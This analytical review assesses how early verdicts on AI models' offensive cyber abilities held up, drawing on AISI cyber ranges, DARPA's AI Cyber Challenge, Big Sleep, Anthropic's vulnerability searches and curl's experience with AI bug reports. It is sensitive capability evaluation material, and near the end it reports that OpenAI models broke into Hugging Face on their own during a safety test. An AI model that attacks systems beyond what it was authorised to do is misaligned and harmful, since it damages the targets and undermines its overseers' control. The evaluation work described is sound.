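Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts in its first evaluation, and in May AISI reported its score as 3 of 10. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10.

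Ten attempts are too few to rank these models with much confidence. Two equally good models, each with a success rate of about 45%, would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The advance over previous models is much clearer, because no earlier model had finished. The scores may also be too low, since Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

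AISI ran GPT-4o on the same range, a rare case of a 2024 model being tried on a 2026 test. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while the newest models kept improving rapidly after the first million tokens. AISI gave GPT-4o at most 10 million tokens, but a larger budget would probably not have helped because the model was already stuck. A better scaffold might have taken it further. Still, the result supports the view that OpenAI's low cyber rating reflected GPT-4o's actual ability, not merely how OpenAI tested it.

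The Last Ones is also relevant to the early verdicts from Google and AISI that models struggled with longer tasks. In November 2024 the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet could plan an attack on a network but not carry it out. Later models can, at least sometimes, carry out such an attack from start to finish on a network built to be vulnerable.

OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for "network navigation." Scores on The Last Ones do not test this claim, because they do not compare a model with those tools.

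Because the range has no active defenders, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, simulates an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs physical equipment. GPT-5.5 failed it. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

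Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports a later test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, in which AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated industrial laboratory. In one case, they took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the edge of the network to the part that controlled the equipment. The scenarios differed from AISI's, so the two sets of results do not show how much models improved between May and October. None of the early verdicts rested on tests of industrial systems.

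### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network has separate parts for the company's ordinary business, systems management and research. It has many of the protections a careful company would use, including a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards individual machines against attack.

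Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route for the models to find, so there might have been no way in. The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details. AISI gave them one goal, to take administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part, and did not tell them how to do it.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

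GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that the five months were the time taken to build the test, not the time a human attacker would need.

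Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. However, every run was against the same network, so we cannot infer from them how often the model would succeed against a different one.

AISI was struck that the models formed hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges. If this description is right, the models did more than apply known techniques quickly, which is all one might have expected from their high CTF scores.

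The result fits OpenAI's ratings of the three models, which had put both Astra models at "Critical" and GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High." One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating.

None of the early verdicts was based on a test nearly as hard as Zero Energy. There was little reason to build one while models were failing much simpler exercises. The result shows that general statements from 2023 and 2024 that models could not plan long attacks are no longer true of the best models. AISI did not report running GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the range, so the result does not establish whether those statements were true of either model.

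Zero Energy also has little bearing on the early verdicts about how much Codex or GPT-4 could help people, because AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

AISI cautioned that it had tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same performance. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and vets people who want broader access. Testing without safeguards does not weaken the finding about the model's ability, since refusals would only have hidden what it can do.

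The lack of defenders matters more. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks and responding to them, so the test gives no evidence that the models could have stayed hidden from a security team or kept their access once it noticed them. There is some reason to think they would have found this difficult. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, reports that the model averaged only 52% on challenges about evading detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

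AISI also misconfigured the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models had no login details, but AISI considers that they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore better evidence that they can take over a hardened network from within than that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

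Other differences from a real company's network are harder to weigh. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Both probably made the attack easier. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or old, half-forgotten systems of the kind most organisations accumulate, so the models had less to search through but also fewer weaknesses to find. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, a better scaffold or a human guiding the model might improve them.

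Irregular's September tests of GPT-6 Astra are hard to reconcile with its performance on Zero Energy. On narrow network attack challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, a gap too small to predict that GPT-6 Astra would always succeed on AISI's range and GPT-5.6 Sol never would. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but in AISI's test the model took over a network that AISI also considered hardened. Irregular's targets may have been better protected, or AISI's misconfiguration may have removed the hardest part of the attack. AISI may also have given the model more time and tokens.

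## Later results in finding unknown flaws in real software

OpenAI's 2023 system card called GPT-4 less effective than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities. This claim is easier to check against later results than most, because it includes a baseline and newly found flaws usually leave a public record once maintainers fix them.

The existing tools were mostly static analysers and fuzzers. A static analyser checks source code for patterns that often cause errors. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. Large open-source projects run both all the time, so when a model finds a flaw in such a project, the older tools have usually either missed it or not properly covered the code that contains it.

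A crash is good evidence of a bug, but someone has to judge whether the bug is a security risk. The people who run the models, the reviewers they hire and the software's maintainers often disagree about this, so the false-report rates below depend heavily on who assessed the reports.

### Big Sleep

Google's security team Project Zero and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind built an AI agent called Big Sleep. In late 2024, Project Zero announced that the agent had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

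People gave the agent a lot of help at the start by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code, removing the trivial ones, and asking it to look for problems related to each change that the developers might not have fixed. They thought a model would do better with a concrete theory to start from than with an open-ended search. The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, then read the code, ran tests, recovered when one failed, and produced an input that crashed the program. The flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from. SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

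The older tools had missed this flaw partly because nobody had run them on the code that contained it. One standard fuzzing set-up left out that part of SQLite, and another used an older version that did not have the flaw. The team then ran a fuzzer on the code with the flaw for 150 CPU-hours without finding it, though they admitted that this fuzzer was poorly suited to a database language.

They called their results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be "at least as effective". So at the end of 2024, the people with some of the best evidence against OpenAI's verdict still held a view quite close to it. They did not publish how many changes the agent had reviewed or how many false alarms it had raised, so readers can infer little from their success about how reliable the agent was.

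Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the weaker models on Cybench, so a model that did badly on hacking challenges could evidently still find a real flaw if experts chose a suitable task and gave it good tools.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes the entrants as fully autonomous systems that used language models on real projects written in C and Java. The organisers planted flaws in the software, so they knew what there was to find, which people searching real code usually don't.

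Nearly 40 systems took part in the semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2024, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. They searched five projects, including SQLite and the core of the Linux operating system, and found 22 planted flaws. That was 37% of the total, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the final a year later, seven systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43. DARPA originally gave the total as 70, which would make the share 77%, but corrected it after a review. The older figure still appears in DARPA's slides from the event, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

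Better models are only one possible reason for the rise from 37% to 86%. The teams had another year to improve their systems, and the final used different flaws, spread over 28 code repositories instead of five. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their models, much more than the teams had received for the semifinal. Both percentages include every flaw that at least one team found, so a typical single system found a smaller share.

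The finalists combined language models with conventional tools. They spent about $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on the models and the rest on other computing. DARPA's programme manager credited the combination. Without a run of the conventional tools alone, we cannot tell how much of the 86% the models contributed.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, one of which the maintainers discovered and fixed around the same time. In the semifinal they had found only one, in SQLite. That discovery was why the Big Sleep team chose SQLite for its own search. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. It scored teams partly on accuracy but did not announce an overall rate of false reports.

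### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (2025) is a much larger test, with 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The model gets the source code and a written description of a flaw, and must produce an input that reproduces it. The best combinations of model and agent succeeded about 20% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with DARPA's 86%, because CyberGym scored one combination at a time, while DARPA pooled the results of seven systems that teams had spent up to two years building.

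Because the model is told what the flaw is, the 20% score measures how well it can reproduce a flaw, not how well it can discover one. As a by-product of the work, the researchers also found 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete fixes for old flaws. Those 52 findings are more relevant to OpenAI's verdict than the 20% score is.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that does cover discovery. It tests whether an agent can find a flaw, prove that it exists and write a patch, using 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

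### Anthropic's searches in 2026

The counts rose sharply in 2026. In February Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. Its staff ran the model in an isolated test environment with "little to no prompting", according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). That is far less help than Google's researchers gave Big Sleep.

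A smaller result from March is in some ways stronger evidence, because the software's maintainers judged it. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

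In April Anthropic withheld its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations to search their own software for flaws, an effort it called Project Glasswing. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The increase may partly reflect a longer or more thorough search. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

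Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the results. By May the model had listed 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be genuine, so 9.4% were false reports. They agreed with the high or critical rating for 1,094 of the genuine flaws, which means the model had overrated the severity of about three in ten.

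The figures had grown by 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) updated its public dashboard, which covers all severities and several Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities listed by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
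| Known to be patched | 629 |

The 94.2% covers only the sixth of the findings that the firms had checked. Anthropic sends those that look serious for checking first, so a smaller share of the rest may be valid. "Valid" also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the code is hard to reach. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

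By that measure, the results are much smaller. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Five months into the project, the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck calculated from Anthropic's records that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer.

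Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for the delay. People have to reproduce each flaw, write a report and design a fix, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. By convention, finders also keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that attackers cannot use it first. The small number of patches therefore mainly reflects how little time maintainers have, and is weak evidence that the other findings are false. But Schneier has a point, because outsiders still cannot check most of the total. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, which lets people later confirm that it did not change the details but does not prove that the flaw was real.

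### Daniel Stenberg and curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. He has written about AI bug reports since January 2024 and does not sell an AI model. His statements seem to swing from contempt to praise, often because some were about the reports people sent him and others were about what skilled people could do with the tools.

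Curl used to pay bounties for reports of genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg's blog post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (daniel.haxx.se) described people pasting curl's code into a chatbot and sending him the output in the hope of a bounty. One report, written in neat, convincing English, described a serious flaw. Stenberg read the code three times and questioned the sender before concluding that the flaw did not exist. He complained that well-written worthless reports took longer to dismiss than obviously bad ones.

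This judgement was about the reports, and he was more careful about the technology. He wrote that "we have yet to find good examples" of AI helping to find security problems, but said he was convinced that working tools would come. He suspected that even a little human checking would greatly improve the results.

In May 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced an instant ban on anyone who submitted what he considered AI rubbish. His statement, reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), said the project had still "not seen a single valid security report done with AI help". This was presumably true of the reports curl had received, but it would already have been a misleading guide to what AI could do, because Big Sleep had found its SQLite flaw seven months earlier.

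Curl received its first accurate AI report three months later, from the Big Sleep team. Stenberg writes in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that the researcher Joshua Rogers then sent him over two hundred possible problems, found mostly with the AI code analyser ZeroPath. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle sent more. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October 2025, the two men listed 809 items in total, and about 15% were real problems that the project fixed. Most of these were ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities.

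These lists are probably the most direct test of OpenAI's 2023 comparison. Curl's developers already ran at least five static analysers and a fuzzing service on their code and fixed every problem these tools reported. An AI tool then found dozens more. Stenberg thought one reason was that ordinary analysers need a working build of the program, and curl can be built in so many ways that some of its code had hardly ever been analysed. The AI tools could read all of it. They also found places where the code did not match its comments or the rules of a network protocol. He still called the tools an evolutionary step and not a revolution, but said he might be speaking too early.

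Worthless reports kept coming throughout this period. In his talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg said that fewer than one report in twenty was valid by the time he ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. Two weeks later Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reported on a conference speech in which Stenberg described both the flood of bad reports and AI tools that found flaws other tools had missed. Both could be true because careless and careful people were using the same technology.

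The reports improved from March. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that junk reports had stopped being a problem and that 15–16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability. That was about the same rate as before AI reports arrived. By January 2024 the bounty had drawn 415 reports, of which 64, or 15%, were confirmed vulnerabilities. Developers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. When asked on social media what curl had done differently, Stenberg (as bagder) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That cannot be the whole explanation, because curl had just stopped paying for reports, which gave people who only wanted the money a good reason to stop sending them.

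Stenberg was much less impressed by Mythos Preview. In May 2026 someone with access to the model scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him. According to his post on daniel.haxx.se, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. He concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", but he also wrote that AI analysers in general were significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

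This supports Schneier's doubts about Mythos but does not settle the matter. Stenberg saw the result of one scan, which someone else ran, and did not know how much computing it had used. Earlier tools had also already found the easier bugs. But there were clearly more bugs to find. Paganini (2026) reports in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* that curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release six weeks after Stenberg's post, including one that was 25 years old. Aisle had found six of them, more than any other security organisation. Most of the 18 were presumably in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it.

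In November Anthropic sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service that the project had asked to join. Stenberg reviewed the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The table compares them with the May scan and the bounty reports up to January 2024, most of which did not involve AI.

| Source of the claims | Claimed | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
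| Bounty reports to January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
| Mythos Preview scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. But by curl's standards, only 11% of the claims were vulnerabilities. Curl is unusually well checked, and its team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere. Still, the outside firms that Anthropic pays and the maintainers who have to fix the code could easily disagree about thousands of findings. Stenberg found the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability.

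By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In May its total for the project's entire history had been 188, including some from 2026. Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from the last few months had involved AI to some extent. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he said the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In July the project refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could rest.

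Few of the flaws were serious. In May Stenberg noted that all those found in the last few years were of low or medium severity, and that curl had last published a high-severity one in October 2023. In the autumn he announced on his blog that curl would bring forward its October release to fix another high-severity flaw and 21 lesser ones (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026). He did not say how the reporter had found the high-severity flaw.

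OpenAI's verdict therefore stopped being true of later models between late 2024 and autumn 2025. In late 2024, Google's researchers still expected a good fuzzer to match their agent. In autumn 2025, AI analysers found problems in curl that its existing tools had missed. None of these results comes from GPT-4, so they don't show whether the verdict was right about that model. The older tools are still useful. DARPA's finalists combined models with other techniques, and curl still runs its earlier analysers and fuzzers.

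### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

Almost all of these counts are of flaws found rather than working exploits. To confirm a flaw, a reviewer may only need to see the program crash or misbehave. An attacker needs more, such as a way to run commands on the machine, and often has to get past protections meant to stop a single flaw from allowing that. Many of the flaws reported to Stenberg in 2026 were real but of little use to an attacker, because they depended on combinations of options that nobody was likely to use.

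Models have also improved at building exploits, the other skill rated poor in the GPT-4 card, though the published evidence is thinner. Mythos Preview built a working exploit for a flaw it had found in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The exploit would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview scored highest on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of how well models develop exploits. Anthropic supported the development of both tests, and a model can score highest without succeeding often. The security company XBOW, which has its own test of exploits against websites, called the model a "significant step up over all existing models".

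The gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it has narrowed in another way. Stenberg says AI reports now often include a good reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the flaw. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, and now takes "a prompt or two". A reproducer is not an exploit, but it helps maintainers and gives attackers a start.

Anthropic said in May that many publicly available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities but could not exploit them as effectively as Mythos Preview, which the public still could not use.

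## Three views of how well the verdicts held up

By the end of 2026, the best models could do most of what the early verdicts had said models could not do. Some people think the verdicts were right when published and then went out of date. Others think many were wrong from the start, because the testers did not bring out everything the models could do. Still others think that real attacks matter most, and that the verdicts remain largely right about them.

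### The verdicts were right for their date

The testers come closest to this view, mostly in the caveats to their own results. On this view, a test of a named model on a given date does not show what later models can do. AISI called its May 2024 results a snapshot and said they gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". Codex's developers limited their verdict to its capability at the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a hardened network in 2026 therefore does not refute a 2024 statement about GPT-4o.

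Their next premise is that the tests were reasonable for their time. In 2024 AISI checked its general scaffold on GAIA, a public set of tasks for AI assistants, and scored 25%. The best published scaffold scored 32% and the next best 24%, so AISI's was not far behind the best. However, the check did not cover the specialised scaffold AISI used for the harder hacking challenges.

Testers working separately also found much the same weakness. Irregular writes that in its assessments from around mid-2024, models consistently failed challenges designed by experts and routinely failed tasks that needed only foundational skills. Weak testing could be the whole explanation only if Irregular, Google and two governments' institutes all missed the same abilities. That is possible, since testers tend to borrow each other's methods, but it is less likely than one tester missing them.

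Finally, later models did better under similar test conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model had five attempts at each of 71 CTF challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Newer models solved more challenges in at least two of their five attempts, and the gains were largest on the hard challenges. On The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models tested stopped making progress before its budget ran out, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

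Better testing is unlikely to explain much of those gains, since all the models had the same large budget. But the oldest model in the study dates from April 2025, so the results only indirectly support the view that the models of 2023 and 2024 were weak.

This view is least convincing where a verdict was broader than the test behind it. OpenAI said that GPT-4 "doesn't improve upon existing tools" for exploitation but gave no scores or number of attempts, so a defender can't narrow the claim to a particular test result. Also, if every verdict applied only to its own test, hardly any could be wrong.

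### Many verdicts were wrong when issued

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, disputed the leading developers' verdicts in June 2024. According to IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days*, he said that the developers all ran safety checks before release and all reported that their models were no better than automatic scanners at finding vulnerabilities, but that this was "not actually the case."

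His evidence was an experiment on 15 real vulnerabilities of at least medium severity, all discovered after GPT-4's training data ended. Several copies of GPT-4 working as a team exploited 53% of them within five attempts, without being told what the flaws were. A GPT-4 agent given descriptions of the flaws was at most 1.4 times as successful, and open-source scanners exploited none. The researchers called the flaws zero-days because the agents did not know about them, according to the abstract Schneier reproduces in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*. The term usually means that the software's maintainers do not know about the flaw either.

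Kang thought the developers had gone wrong by judging a chatbot rather than an agent. When a person describes a website to a chatbot, the model gets only what that person noticed and chose to pass on, so the result depends partly on the person. An agent can look at the site itself, try something and see what happens.

The charge fits OpenAI's GPT-4 verdict well, because OpenAI explicitly compared the model with existing tools. It fits Google's verdict on Gemini less well, because Google had given its models a command line and reported their performance on challenges rather than comparing them with scanners.

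Kang also conceded that agents were not widespread when GPT-4 came out, and testers can't be faulted for not using a method that did not exist. But ARC had already run GPT-4 as a simple agent in its self-copying test, so the basic idea was available by March 2023. OpenAI did not mention using an agent in its account of its cybersecurity tests.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that developers elicited their models' abilities poorly, and that even the published scores did not support the conclusions because the companies rarely explained what score would have changed their minds. OpenAI said its models could not do well enough on professional-level CTFs to be dangerous, yet its Deep Research system had scored 70% on them without using the internet. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better on three cyber ranges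 than an older model, which had already passed two of them, but still ruled out dangerous ability without making its reasoning clear. Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google DeepMind, because its low scores did suggest that its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities, though DeepMind had not published its thresholds either.

Those reports covered models from 2025. The same complaint applies even more strongly to OpenAI's 2023 verdict on GPT-4, which included no scores.

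Stein-Perlman's main example from the earlier period is the retest of GPT-4 Turbo on Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* with a better scaffold. He conceded that the model "didn't actually have dangerous cyber capabilities", but objected to Meta's reasoning because tests that missed so much could not have ruled such capabilities out. The evidence that tests were inadequate is better than the evidence that verdicts were false. Inadequate testing is fairly easy to show, but to show that a verdict was false, someone has to get the same model to do what the tester said it could not. Kang tried this, whereas Stein-Perlman mostly did not.

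Developers sometimes admit to weak elicitation. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that giving the model only basic tools may have underestimated its abilities. In November 2026, the developer Reflection judged its model's ability to carry out attacks autonomously "competent but clearly bounded". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Reflection had used a scaffold not tuned for cybersecurity.

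Token budgets offer more support, though less than first appears. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model's score was still rising when its budget ran out:

*g* = [*y*(*C*) − *y*(*C*/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *y*(*C*) is the percentage of attempts that succeed within a budget of *C* tokens, and *g* is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in the budget. A score counted as still rising if *g* was at least 1. On the CTF challenges, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so the tests had not reached any model's limit.

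However, the mark is low. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a model passes if the last doubling of its budget adds 0.3 percentage points. With 355 attempts per model, two extra successes are enough. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models make better use of large budgets, so a fixed budget understates their abilities more than those of older models. Small budgets may therefore have distorted the verdicts of 2023 and 2024 less than they would distort one today.

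### The verdicts are still right about real attacks

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) of Cisco, makes the fullest argument for separating test scores from danger. It starts from the usual way of assessing risk, which is to identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. Testers identify a hazard when they choose which ability to test. The score gives some indication of how often attackers might use that ability, because they are unlikely to rely on a tool that seldom works, but the test measures nothing else about the risk.

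Lukošiūtė and Swanda list the missing factors. Attackers are more likely to adopt a model if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets at once, takes little skill to use or helps them get past defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it lets many more people carry out attacks.

Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and studies had shown that models write effective phishing emails. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. If losing free addresses reduced phishing that much, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had been limiting it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda admit that the cause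 is unclear and that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then tried their method on a case of their own, giving three models 100 requests for routine technical help that an attacker might want, worded so that the purpose was not obvious. The models complied with at least 90% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate, because this help sped up familiar work and would not let a complete novice carry out an attack. They called the results preliminary, and their requests left out some stages of an attack, including getting in.

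Security practitioners had made similar objections earlier. In February 2024 the Illinois group reported that GPT-4 could exploit 11 of 15 vulnerabilities in websites built for the test. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, replied that the group had not compared the model with existing tools, some of which had long automated the same attacks. He also pointed out that when the group tested GPT-4 on about 50 live websites, chosen because they looked old and neglected, it found one flaw, which exposed no personal information. He saw no significant new ability "just yet". In April he also rejected the group's next study, in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024).

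In its later experiments, the group partly answered him by including scanners, which scored zero. Those experiments did less to address his point about live websites, because they again used flaws the researchers already knew were there.

The argument took new forms in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and was released to the public without catastrophe. A writer for the think tank CEPA argued that the major intelligence powers had probably had similar abilities for years, and that Mythos only made finding and exploiting flaws cheaper. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt a model partly because of lower cost and ease of use, and a person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos needed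 less detailed instructions than earlier models.

Phishing may also be a poor guide to other attacks. Anthropic agrees that writing an exploit is only one step in a real campaign, since attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But it says a shortage of experts has historically held up exploit writing more than any other step, and that models have largely removed this bottleneck. If that is right, better models could matter much more for exploit writing than they did for phishing emails.

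Evidence from outside the laboratory has also begun to count against this view. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during a safety test.

The argument also gives the early verdicts only limited support. Lukošiūtė and Swanda made it to criticise researchers who treated a high score as proof of danger, not to defend the verdicts. By the same reasoning, a low score is not proof of safety. Most of the early verdicts were about what models could do, so someone who now defends them by pointing to the small number of AI attacks is defending a different claim.

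### What a failed test can rule out

Anyone who holds one of these three views has to answer Barnett and Thiergart's argument that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. A model that fails a test might succeed with better tools. A model that is weak at several parts of a task might also pick up the missing skill from material a user gives it.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people, but only if testers have some advantage over the attackers, such as access to versions without safety training or the ability to train the model further for hacking. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. They also thought the tests of 2024 were very likely missing abilities that mattered.

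Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, were more hopeful that a developer could defend a "cannot" verdict. They set out what it would have to show:

1. It has picked the easiest ways in which the model could do unacceptable harm, for example by raising a person with ordinary technical skills to the level of a security apprentice. If the model can't manage these, harder ones are unlikely to be a concern.
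2. It has chosen tasks that stand in well for the real activity, and has set pass marks by finding out how people at each level do without the model.
3. It has kept improving the prompts, tools and training until no known method would predictably bring a large gain.
4. Independent reviewers have checked the work.

They also say the case could fail if commercial pressure leads a developer to choose tasks that its model does badly on, or if a hostile state has better training data than the testers. Their main remedy for the hidden gains is to set the pass mark low enough to leave a margin. They admit that reliable data on how much models help people is scarce, which makes any such case less credible.

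Judging by what the developers published, none of the 2023 verdicts came close to this standard. The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 came closer. Its tasks were graded by the level of human skill they required, and testers tried giving the model hints, but the institutes said they had too little time.

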